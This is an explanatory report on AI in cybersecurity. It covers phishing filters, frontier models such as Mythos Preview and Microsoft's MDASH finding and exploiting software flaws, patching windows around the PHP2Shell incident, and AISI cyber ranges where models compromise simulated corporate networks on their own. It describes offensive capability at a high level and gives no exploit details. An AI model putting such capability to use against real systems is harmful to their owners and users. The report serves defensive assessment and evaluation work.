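Software can catch some AI-written phishing, but detection rates vary widely. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 genuine ones. GPT-4o flagged 15% of the AI-written emails from the trial. At Braunschweig, the university's commercial filter caught one of 3,949 phishing emails. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three tools for detecting harmful content, and none of the tools flagged a single conversation.

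Eighteen genuine emails are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged one genuine email in ten would have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms, because most email is genuine. Suppose 1% of emails are phishing, and a filter catches 97% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 emails, it would catch 97 phishing emails and flag 99 genuine ones, so about half of its warnings would be wrong.

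Heiding and Lermen point out that a malicious email and a legitimate one can contain exactly the same words. A real supplier and a fraudster might both write that an invoice is due. The two emails differ in who sent them and where the link or the money goes. Attackers can also test their drafts against the same models that defenders use. The most dependable defences are therefore those that still work after someone has believed the message.

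Passkeys are one example. A passkey is a cryptographic key, usually stored on a phone or computer, that replaces a password and works only with the website it was created for. If the freight company's clerk follows a link to a perfect copy of the login page, her browser will not use the passkey there because the address is different, even if she doesn't notice. A code sent by text message gives less protection, since she could type it into the fake page along with her password. The company also has to switch off password login, or an attacker can still use the fake page to collect her password.

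Passkeys do not stop someone from opening a malicious file. Czybik and colleagues recommend limiting what each account can reach, dividing up the network and opening risky files in isolation, so that one mistake does not expose everything. They also suggest training staff to expect personalised phishing, but acknowledge that studies disagree about how well such training works.

A passkey also wouldn't stop the clerk from paying a false invoice, so the company needs a rule about payments. For example, she could call the supplier on a number already in the company's records before paying into a new bank account, and a second person could approve any large transfer. The same rule protects against a cloned voice, as long as it makes no exception for an urgent call from the director. Banks can add another check. One of the older volunteers who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, told Heiding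 and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

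## How good are frontier models at finding flaws in software?

The gang does not need to fool anyone at the freight company if it can get in through a flaw in the booking program. Frontier models are now very good at finding such flaws. For example, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release after searching its code with Claude Mythos Preview. It is less clear how much of the recent jump comes from better models and how much from better harnesses and more searching.

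### What a model adds to older methods

Experts find flaws by reading source code and working out what could go wrong. They can find very subtle ones, but the work is slow and few people do it well. The main automated method is fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing costs little to run, but it reaches some parts of a program much more easily than others, as Mozilla, which develops Firefox, explains in *The zero-days are numbered*.

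Suppose the booking program sometimes shows one customer another customer's bookings. It doesn't crash when this happens, so a fuzzer would probably miss the problem. Someone reading the code carefully might notice that one part of the program assumes another part has already checked who the customer is. A model can do this across far more code than a person could. With a suitable harness, it can also run the program to test whether a suspected flaw is real, and discard it if not.

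Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. They thought the flaw would be hard to exploit, so it may not be very dangerous even though it was hard to find.

### Anthropic's search with Mythos Preview

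Anthropic's researchers gave the model a program and its source code on a system isolated from the internet. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. Each copy read code, ran the program to test suspected flaws and wrote a report. Another copy then reviewed the report and filtered out flaws that were real but trivial. In almost every case, nobody intervened after the initial instruction.

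Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen less serious findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so the average cost per finding is a fairer measure. If "several dozen" means 40, that average is under $500.

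More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld nearly all the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports instead. When Anthropic later releases one of these reports, anyone can check whether it matches the fingerprint. A match proves that Anthropic had the report in April, but not that the flaw is serious.

Professional reviewers had checked 198 reports by then and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The ratings were less accurate in a larger sample. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the programme that gives selected organisations access to the model, covered 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating, which means the model had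 overrated almost a third of the real flaws.

The model had rated a total of 6,202 open-source flaws as high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all of them and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which assumes that the unchecked reports are as accurate as the checked ones. Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had also found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged the model's rate of false reports to be lower than human testers'.

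### From a suspicion to a patch

A headline count of "vulnerabilities found" can mean anything from possible flaws a model has flagged to flaws that have been patched. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview and its other models have found in open-source software.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
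| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic, without the firms' review | 3,225 of the 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. "Confirmed" is also a broad category that includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers choose not to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic lowered some of its totals in November after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates of one another.

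A patch is stronger evidence, because someone responsible for the software has agreed that the problem is real and changed the code. But volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, so the 629 patches understate how many of the reports are real.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but thought there was "something fishy" about the data, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding details. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, noted in June that Anthropic's public record showed only 27 fixed flaws and gave severity ratings without the measurements behind them. Some patches were also older than Anthropic's reports, which suggests someone else had found those flaws first. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability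 data.

Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism. By November its findings had received 733 identifiers in standard vulnerability databases, and the company had published details of many of them. Outsiders still cannot examine most of the candidates.

### The 271 Firefox vulnerabilities

Mozilla's results are easier to trust because its own engineers had to fix the flaws, and false reports would have wasted their time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that earlier experiments with models such as GPT-4 produced too many false reports to be practical. The newer harness has the model write a test that should trigger the suspected bug, then runs it. If the test doesn't trigger the bug, the harness can dismiss the report.

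This works particularly well for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place, because standard tools detect them very reliably. Anthropic concentrated on them partly for this reason. It sent Mozilla 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, and all of them were genuine. This low rate of false reports may not carry over to flaws like the one in the booking program, where the software appears to work normally but shows the wrong person's data.

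Some people doubted at first that the 271 vulnerabilities were serious. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that the official advisory credited Claude with only three entries, and concluded that many of the rest were probably minor. Mozilla then explained that it groups bugs found by its own staff under shared entries, and published a breakdown of the 271: 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

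Mozilla gives a "high severity" rating to flaws that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger. It judges them by the kind of crash they cause and assumes that an attacker could exploit any of them with enough effort, so the rating does not mean that Mozilla had a working exploit. Firefox also runs each website in a sandbox, an isolated compartment, so attackers usually have to combine several flaws to take over a computer. Mozilla's records show the model repeatedly trying one type of escape from the sandbox and failing, because engineers had already redesigned that part of the browser.

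Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outside researchers reported 41 of them. Apart from those and the 271, another 111 came in roughly equal parts from Mythos Preview, other models, and older techniques such as fuzzing.

Mythos Preview's predecessor, Opus 4.6, had found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them high severity, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Between the two models' searches, Mozilla built its own harness and began running many searches in parallel. Mozilla credits both the models and the harness for the improvement, so we can't tell from these numbers how much better Mythos Preview was than Opus 4.6.

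Mozilla considers Mythos Preview as capable as the world's best security researchers, but says the model has found no bug that an elite researcher could not have found. The gain is in the number of bugs found, because elite researchers are scarce and a model can examine parts of the code that they would never have had time to read.

### Microsoft's MDASH

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a harness that coordinates more than 100 specialised AI agents running on several models. Some agents look for possible flaws, and others argue for and against each one. The harness then merges duplicates and, where it can, tries to prove that a flaw is real by triggering it. If one model reports a flaw and another cannot refute it, the harness treats the report as more credible.

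In May 2026 Microsoft announced 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical, that its researchers had found with MDASH. It also tested the harness on a private sample program where its staff had planted 21 flaws. MDASH found all 21 and reported no false positives. Microsoft had never published the program, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. But the test was small, and a system that misses one flaw in ten would still find all 21 about 11% of the time.

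Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to see whether it would find flaws that people had since discovered. It found 96% of the 28 flaws in one component and all seven in the other. For the first component, MDASH used an add-on that Microsoft's engineers had written specifically for that software, so the result partly reflects their expertise. Microsoft cautions that MDASH may not find future flaws at the same rate.

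Microsoft's June 2026 monthly release contained 206 patches, its largest on record, according to ASD. ASD mentioned the record alongside MDASH but did not attribute the patches to MDASH.

### What CyberGym scores measure

Microsoft and ASD both cite *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. In the standard version of the test, a model receives the vulnerable code and a general description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable program but not the patched version. Because the model is told that a flaw exists, a high score is only indirect evidence that it can find new ones.

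MDASH scored 88.45% in May 2026, the highest on the public leaderboard at the time, and the next entry scored 83.1%. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had scored 74%. The top scores are close to the highest possible, because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Microsoft also found that in 82% of the cases where MDASH looked in the wrong part of the code, the description was vague and did not name a function or file.

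A difference between 90% and 95% may therefore reflect tuning for the benchmark more than skill at finding flaws, as the security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. The company wants tests that require models to find unknown flaws and that count false reports. The flaws in CyberGym are also public, so a model may have memorized some during training. The Berkeley group behind the benchmark has since introduced CyberGym-E2E, which covers more of the process from discovery to patching, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026).

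### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026. It assessed finding a flaw and building an exploit as separate abilities and reached a different conclusion about each.

For exploits, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who had argued that the two models were equally good were often looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

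Epoch was less sure about finding flaws, because no public benchmark of that ability still left room for higher scores. In a separate count, it found that 21 major software organisations disclosed more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June as in their record month before the Mythos announcement. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search for flaws, and organisations might have found many of the same ones if they had spent as much on searching with older models.

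Epoch's best counterexample was curl, a data transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and made four false reports, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the earlier tools. Epoch took this as a sign that older models were already very good at finding flaws. It could also mean that curl had so few flaws left that even a much better model would have found little.

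One of Anthropic's private tests gives a more direct comparison, because each model had the same number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs, and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level severity scale. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest levels, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, and neither older model took full control of any. However, the same number of attempts may not have cost the same for each model.

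The gap was even wider when the flaws were already known. Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. These results support Epoch's view that the larger advance was in building exploits.

Epoch also thought Mythos Preview had probably made searching for flaws more practical by producing fewer false reports and better judging which flaws mattered. The ability to build exploits helps here, since building one is a good way to check that a flaw is real.

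The industry has not rejected this view. Anthropic wrote in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Testimony from an industry body, Frontier Model Forum's *The AI security landscape*, argues that the ability to find real flaws has improved along a consistent trend since at least 2024, when an AI agent found and patched one in the SQLite database during a US government challenge. Schneier goes further and disputes that Mythos Preview is any better than other models at finding flaws. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's crash test unless the private results are misleading.

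### How much depends on the harness

In its July update, ASD wrote that a well-engineered harness can matter as much as the model, citing CyberGym results. MDASH topped the CyberGym leaderboard using models anyone could buy, which suggests that good engineering can make up for not having the strongest model. But leaderboard entries can differ in model, harness and spending all at once, so MDASH's five-point lead does not show how much the harness contributed.

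A better experiment would test each of two models with the same two harnesses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mid-tier model finds 30 of 100 flaws with a basic harness and 60 with a good one, while a top model finds 60 with the basic harness and 80 with the good one. The mid-tier model with the good harness then matches the top model with the basic one, as ASD described, but the top model still finds more when both use the same harness.

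Mozilla's harness found many flaws with Opus 4.6, and when engineers switched to a stronger model, the system got better at finding bugs, writing tests for them and explaining their impact. Anthropic got its own results with Mythos Preview using a fairly simple harness, so a strong model can also make up for modest engineering.

A good harness keeps its value when models change. Microsoft says it can test a new model in MDASH by changing a setting, and it later added its own security model (*Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*). Several organisations, including Anthropic and the network company Cisco, have openly released harnesses or harness designs for defenders to use. However, ASD warns that a harness that finds and patches flaws can also find and exploit them. Restricting access to the strongest model therefore gives less protection than it would if attackers' results depended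 on the model alone.

### Can cheaper models find the same flaws?

The security company AISLE tested whether finding the flaws Anthropic had showcased required Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, reported giving eight small or inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, the part of the FreeBSD operating system's code that contained a flaw. All eight identified it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process). The old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One of the eight explained it fully, and another classified the code as secure.

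AISLE sells a system that competes with Anthropic's and works with many models, so it benefits if people believe that the model matters less than the system around it. The main objection to the tests, however, is that the researchers had already picked out the few relevant lines of code, so the models did not have to search an operating system for them. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the debate, adds that the models received hints about what to look for. Fort acknowledged that the tests did not show that small models could find the flaws on their own, but argued that a good harness could narrow the search for them.

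A harness that splits a program into pieces would also show the model thousands of flawless pieces. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the original test to telling a needle from a single straw. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of the models both the flawed FreeBSD code and the corrected version, three times each. The models reported a flaw in the flawed code all 18 times, but also in the corrected code 12 times out of 18.

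Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small units of code), and ten of them contain a flaw. A model that flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones would produce 6,670 reports, and only one in 667 would be right. The share of sound functions flagged would probably be lower in practice, because most functions would look less suspicious than corrected code, which closely resembles flawed code. One of the six models made no mistakes on either the flawed or the corrected code. If a harness can test each report automatically, false reports waste computing time rather than an expert's attention.

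AISLE's later search of FreeBSD is better evidence because nobody had picked out the code in advance. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort writes that the company's system searched FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its own scan and found three more vulnerabilities, which FreeBSD confirmed. A rival system can therefore find flaws that Anthropic's search missed, but this isn't evidence that small models can do so alone, because AISLE combines commercial models with open ones that it has trained further, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026).

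There is less evidence that cheaper models match Mythos Preview at building exploits. AISLE asked them to describe how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but did not check whether their ideas worked. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that both AISLE's report and another replication with public models left open the possibility that Mythos Preview was still better at building exploits.

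## How long do defenders have to fix a flaw before it is attacked?

Publishing a patch protects users who install it but endangers the rest, because it tells attackers that the flaw exists. By comparing the old code with the new, attackers can often work out where the flaw was. They then try to build an exploit before users update. Frontier models should help them, because the models read code quickly and are good at building exploits. But the average time between patch and attack had fallen sharply before the strongest models arrived. The largest emergency so far over flaws found with AI, in October 2026, led to few confirmed break-ins.

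### Why the average is negative

Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant track the mean "time to exploit", the time from a patch's release to the first known attack. It was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the 2025 figure at an estimated −7 days, which means that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out.

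The average can be negative because it includes zero-days. Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year. They attack four of them 40 days before the patch and the other six 15 days after it:

mean time to exploit = (4 × −40 + 6 × 15) ÷ 10 = −7 days

For six of the ten flaws, users had 15 days to update. If attackers used five zero-days instead of four, the average would fall to −12.5 days, even though nobody had become faster at attacking published flaws. The average is therefore a poor guide to how long an IT manager has after a patch comes out. Kutscher does discuss the fall in the average alongside the growing use of zero-days, particularly by spies who break into routers and similar devices.

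It also counts only the first attack on each flaw. In 2025 at least two groups attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch was released, and three more attacked it afterwards, according to Help Net Security. Prompt patching could still have kept out the three later groups.

The security company Rapid7 uses a different measure, the time from a flaw's disclosure until the US cyber agency CISA adds it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median falls from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is much higher because attackers start using a few flaws long after disclosure. CISA lists a flaw after attackers have used it, so these times could also have fallen because CISA got quicker at listing flaws.

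Both measures leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody attacks. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed, high-severity vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024, but the 2025 figure was only 0.8% of disclosures. But IT managers can't be sure in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

AI did not start the trend towards faster attacks, though it may well speed them up further. Mandiant's average had fallen by 70 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Attackers were already using earlier models, but Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Criminals also sped up in ways that needed no AI. The median time before one group handed its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's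 tools during the break-in.

### What a patching schedule is worth

Suppose the freight company installs all available patches every T days, and attacks on a flaw begin t days after its patch comes out, where t is less than T. The patch is equally likely to come out at any point in the company's cycle, so the wait for the next round of patching is anywhere from 0 to T days. The company is exposed only if the wait is longer than t, which has a probability of (T − t) ÷ T. When that happens, the exposure lasts (T − t) ÷ 2 days on average. Multiplying the two gives:

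mean exposed time = (T − t)² ÷ 2T

| Patching schedule | Attacks begin after 5 days | Attacks begin after 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 10.4 days | 14.8 days |
| Every 7 days | About 7 hours | 3.3 days |
| Every day | None | Under 7 hours |

Faster attacks make a moderate difference to a company that patches monthly, because it was already exposed for ten days per flaw. They make a much larger difference to one that patches weekly, whose exposure rises from about seven hours to more than three days. The weekly patcher would have to patch daily, as ASD now advises, to get back to seven hours.

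The formula assumes that the company installs every patch in each round, that the patches work, and that it makes no exceptions for emergencies. It also assumes that patches come out at random times, but many come out on a schedule. A company that updates the day after Microsoft's monthly release would do much better on Microsoft's flaws than the table suggests. The chance of a break-in depends on exposed time, but also on how many attackers are looking and how reliable their exploits are.

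For a zero-day, the company is exposed from the first attack until its first round of patching after the patch is released. If attacks begin four days before the release and the company patches every T days, the mean exposure is 4 + T ÷ 2 days, which is 19 days with monthly patching and 4.5 days with daily patching. More frequent patching can't remove the first four days, because no patch exists yet.

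Delays outside the company can matter more than its own patching schedule. Suppose the flaw is in a component of the booking program, and the program's supplier takes ten days to pass on the fix. If attacks begin six hours after the component's patch is released, the company is exposed for more than ten days even if it patches daily.

### PHP2Shell, October 2026

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws could let a stranger run code on a website's server without logging in, and they had been there for more than a decade.

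Developers saw the first signs of one of these flaws in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Someone suggested that attackers might be able to exploit it, but nobody found a way. Every fix the security team considered had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs, and the few people who understood that part of PHP had many other responsibilities. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation now calls "a structural failure".

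On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. On 11 August it reported an attack that exploited the problem from 2024, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. The security firm Wiz reported more ways to exploit the problem on 24 August. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that the audit used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit the flaws in practice. In this case AI helped to prove that a problem people had already noticed was dangerous, which fits Epoch AI's view that recent models have advanced most at building exploits.

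PHP's developers publish source code, which others, such as the Linux distributors Debian and Ubuntu, package for users. Volker Dusch, an engineer who worked on the fixes, explained in an interview with Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that distributors received the patch early, under an embargo, so that their users could update as soon as the flaws became public. The team also helped firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepare rules to protect sites that couldn't update immediately.

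The embargo broke down in its last two days. The times below are in UTC and come mainly from *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026).

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit PHP2Shell on one of Amazon's honeypots, which are decoy systems for observing attackers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' official identifiers circulate online, with the wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score |
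| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake and deletes it, but copies spread |
| 21 October, 02:00 to 08:00 | Amazon's honeypots record more attempts, apparently by several attackers |
| 21 October, before 08:00 | Chainguard, a software distributor, publishes patched versions more than six hours early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |
| 21 October, by 14:45 | Cloudflare has seen tens of thousands of attempts since the announcement |
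| 21 October, by 16:00 | Cloudflare's count reaches hundreds of thousands, and later millions |

After the first leak, the Foundation moved the release forward by a day. It did not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix, and many users would have had no easy way to update. Chainguard's chief executive argued that reports of exploits justified releasing the fix early. Barnes argued in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026) that those reports did not hold up. Amazon did record exploit attempts that morning, but it could not tell whether they would have worked on real systems. Dusch worried that anyone can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster, so giving the patch to some users early puts the rest at risk.

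Many organisations, including French public bodies, the Dutch cyber agency and the University of Vienna, took their websites offline until they could patch them. According to Dowling's *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (2026), 32 UK government services went down, mostly as a precaution. EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reported that the Wikimedia Foundation took some supporting services offline. TVP World's *Hacking attempts surge as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026) described emergency shutdowns of banking, airline, rail and tax services.

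### Why so few attacks succeeded

The millions of attempts produced few known break-ins. By 22 October Wordfence, a firewall for WordPress websites, had blocked more than 74,000 exploit attempts and probes. Its makers had not confirmed a compromise on any of the more than five million sites they protect, according to Riley. Dusch checked several exploits that people were showing off on social media and found that they worked only against specially modified software.

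*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collected reports of two successful attacks that followed. Honeypots run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded an attacker running code through PHP2Shell, in evidence dated 24 October. The next day, researchers at the security company Dream found traces of what appeared to be a Chinese, AI-assisted campaign. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with another flaw to take full control of 25 servers, some of them in a US government-affiliated network. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) put the number at 24 firewalls in four countries.

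The flaws turned out to be hard to exploit. One explanation Tsai cites is that the attack depends on the order in which a server handles requests, which is predictable on a test machine but not on a busy website. In late October Wiz still knew of no public exploit that worked against servers in general, though some of its partners had private ones that worked on a variety of targets. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, also credits coordination with large web hosts, which got fixes before the public did.

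PHP2Shell's time to exploit could be −4 days or +3 days, depending on whether one counts the first attempt or the success on Karimi's honeypot. Amazon concluded from the episode that patching deadlines of 7 or 30 days are too long for critical flaws in internet-facing systems, and that organisations should set them in hours. That is sensible advice, because attempts began within hours and the next exploit may work reliably. But working attacks took longer to appear than one might infer from Cloudflare's numbers.

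In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of break-ins doesn't show that it did, because the shutdowns and rapid patching may have prevented others. On 21 October, administrators had no good way to know how hard the flaws would be to exploit, so closing a sensitive service for a few hours was a reasonable precaution.

### The patch wave

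PHP2Shell was a single emergency, but the UK NCSC expects many updates to arrive close together. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that, soon after Mozilla announced its 271 Firefox fixes, Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". Decades of insecure or outdated code, which programmers call technical debt, have left a large stock of undiscovered flaws. If AI finds in months flaws that would once have taken years to find, users will have to install the fixes just as quickly.

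Suppose the freight company's IT manager can test and install 40 patches a month and usually receives 30. If she starts receiving 60, she is 20 behind after one month and 120 behind after six. The exposure formula then understates the danger, because she no longer installs every patch in each round. She could skip the testing, but a faulty update might take down the booking page. The UK NCSC advises starting with systems exposed to the internet and using automatic updates where possible. That would help her reach the most dangerous flaws first and spend less time on the rest.

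Maintainers have to deal with the surge in reported flaws before users do. Between July and mid-October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team group and check reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

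The UK NCSC expects AI to cause a "forced correction" of technical debt, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'*. This supports the optimistic argument that attackers will have less and less to find if maintainers remove flaws faster than programmers add them. Once maintainers fix a flaw and users install the fix, no attacker can use it against them again, however good the attacker's model is. Firefox is a good example because browsers usually update themselves, so a fix soon reaches most users. Maintainers can also search new code before release, when attackers usually can't see it.

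PHP2Shell partly supports the optimists too. Defenders had a working attack 67 days before the first known attempt by anyone else, but they needed 71 days to release the patches. A repair in 2024 would have avoided the emergency. A shortage of people and slow decision-making prevented that repair, and better tools for finding flaws would not have solved either problem.

On a pessimistic view, many systems will stay vulnerable for years after the software is fixed. PHP's developers released patches only for version 8.2 and later. Some distributors adapt fixes for older versions, which the PHP team helped coordinate, but other users have to move to a newer version, and that can mean rewriting old programs. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers still run outdated PHP. Publishing a patch leaves their owners worse off at first, because attackers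 can study it before the owners are able to install it.

Finding more flaws does little for users if the same few people have to fix them. PHP has only one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, although the PHP Foundation also pays contracted developers. Whittaker notes that bug reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. Maintainers of other open-source projects have yet to patch most of the findings Anthropic has sent them.

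Both arguments can be right about different systems. Defenders will probably benefit first with software that updates itself and is maintained by paid engineers, such as browsers. Attackers will probably keep the advantage for longer against old servers, firewalls that nobody updates and programs that their makers no longer maintain. The freight company's booking program could easily end up in the second group. If its small supplier goes out of business, nobody will be left to fix flaws in the program, but attackers can keep using models to look for them.

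## Can a model break into a network by itself?

A flaw in the booking program might get the gang onto the freight company's web server, but they would still have to get through the rest of the network to reach the customer records and backups. In tests, the strongest models of late 2026 can do this without human help. AISI reported in December that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although the models had a head start and nobody was trying to stop them.

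### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attacks or defences. Before it used ranges, AISI mostly relied on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Each challenge tests one or two skills in isolation. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

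A range tests whether a model can combine such skills. The model has to plan an attack, move from one machine to the next and recover when something fails. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model gets access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run.

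AISI counts how many steps the model completes and whether it finishes the attack. The average number of steps helps compare models that never finish, but it doesn't measure damage, because a real attacker might find something worth stealing halfway through, or nothing until the end.

### Results from April to December 2026

| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
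| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Opus 4.6, the best model on The Last Ones before Mythos Preview, completed 16 steps on average. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that finishes in three of ten runs could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so luck may explain some of the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

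The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system (the computers that run physical equipment). The first version got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Models completed the 32-step range before the 7-step one, which suggests that the number of steps doesn't reliably indicate difficulty.

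AISI intended its next range, Zero Energy, to last longer. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK NCSC reviewed the design. The earlier ranges contained a weak route planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range had stronger security and no planted route.

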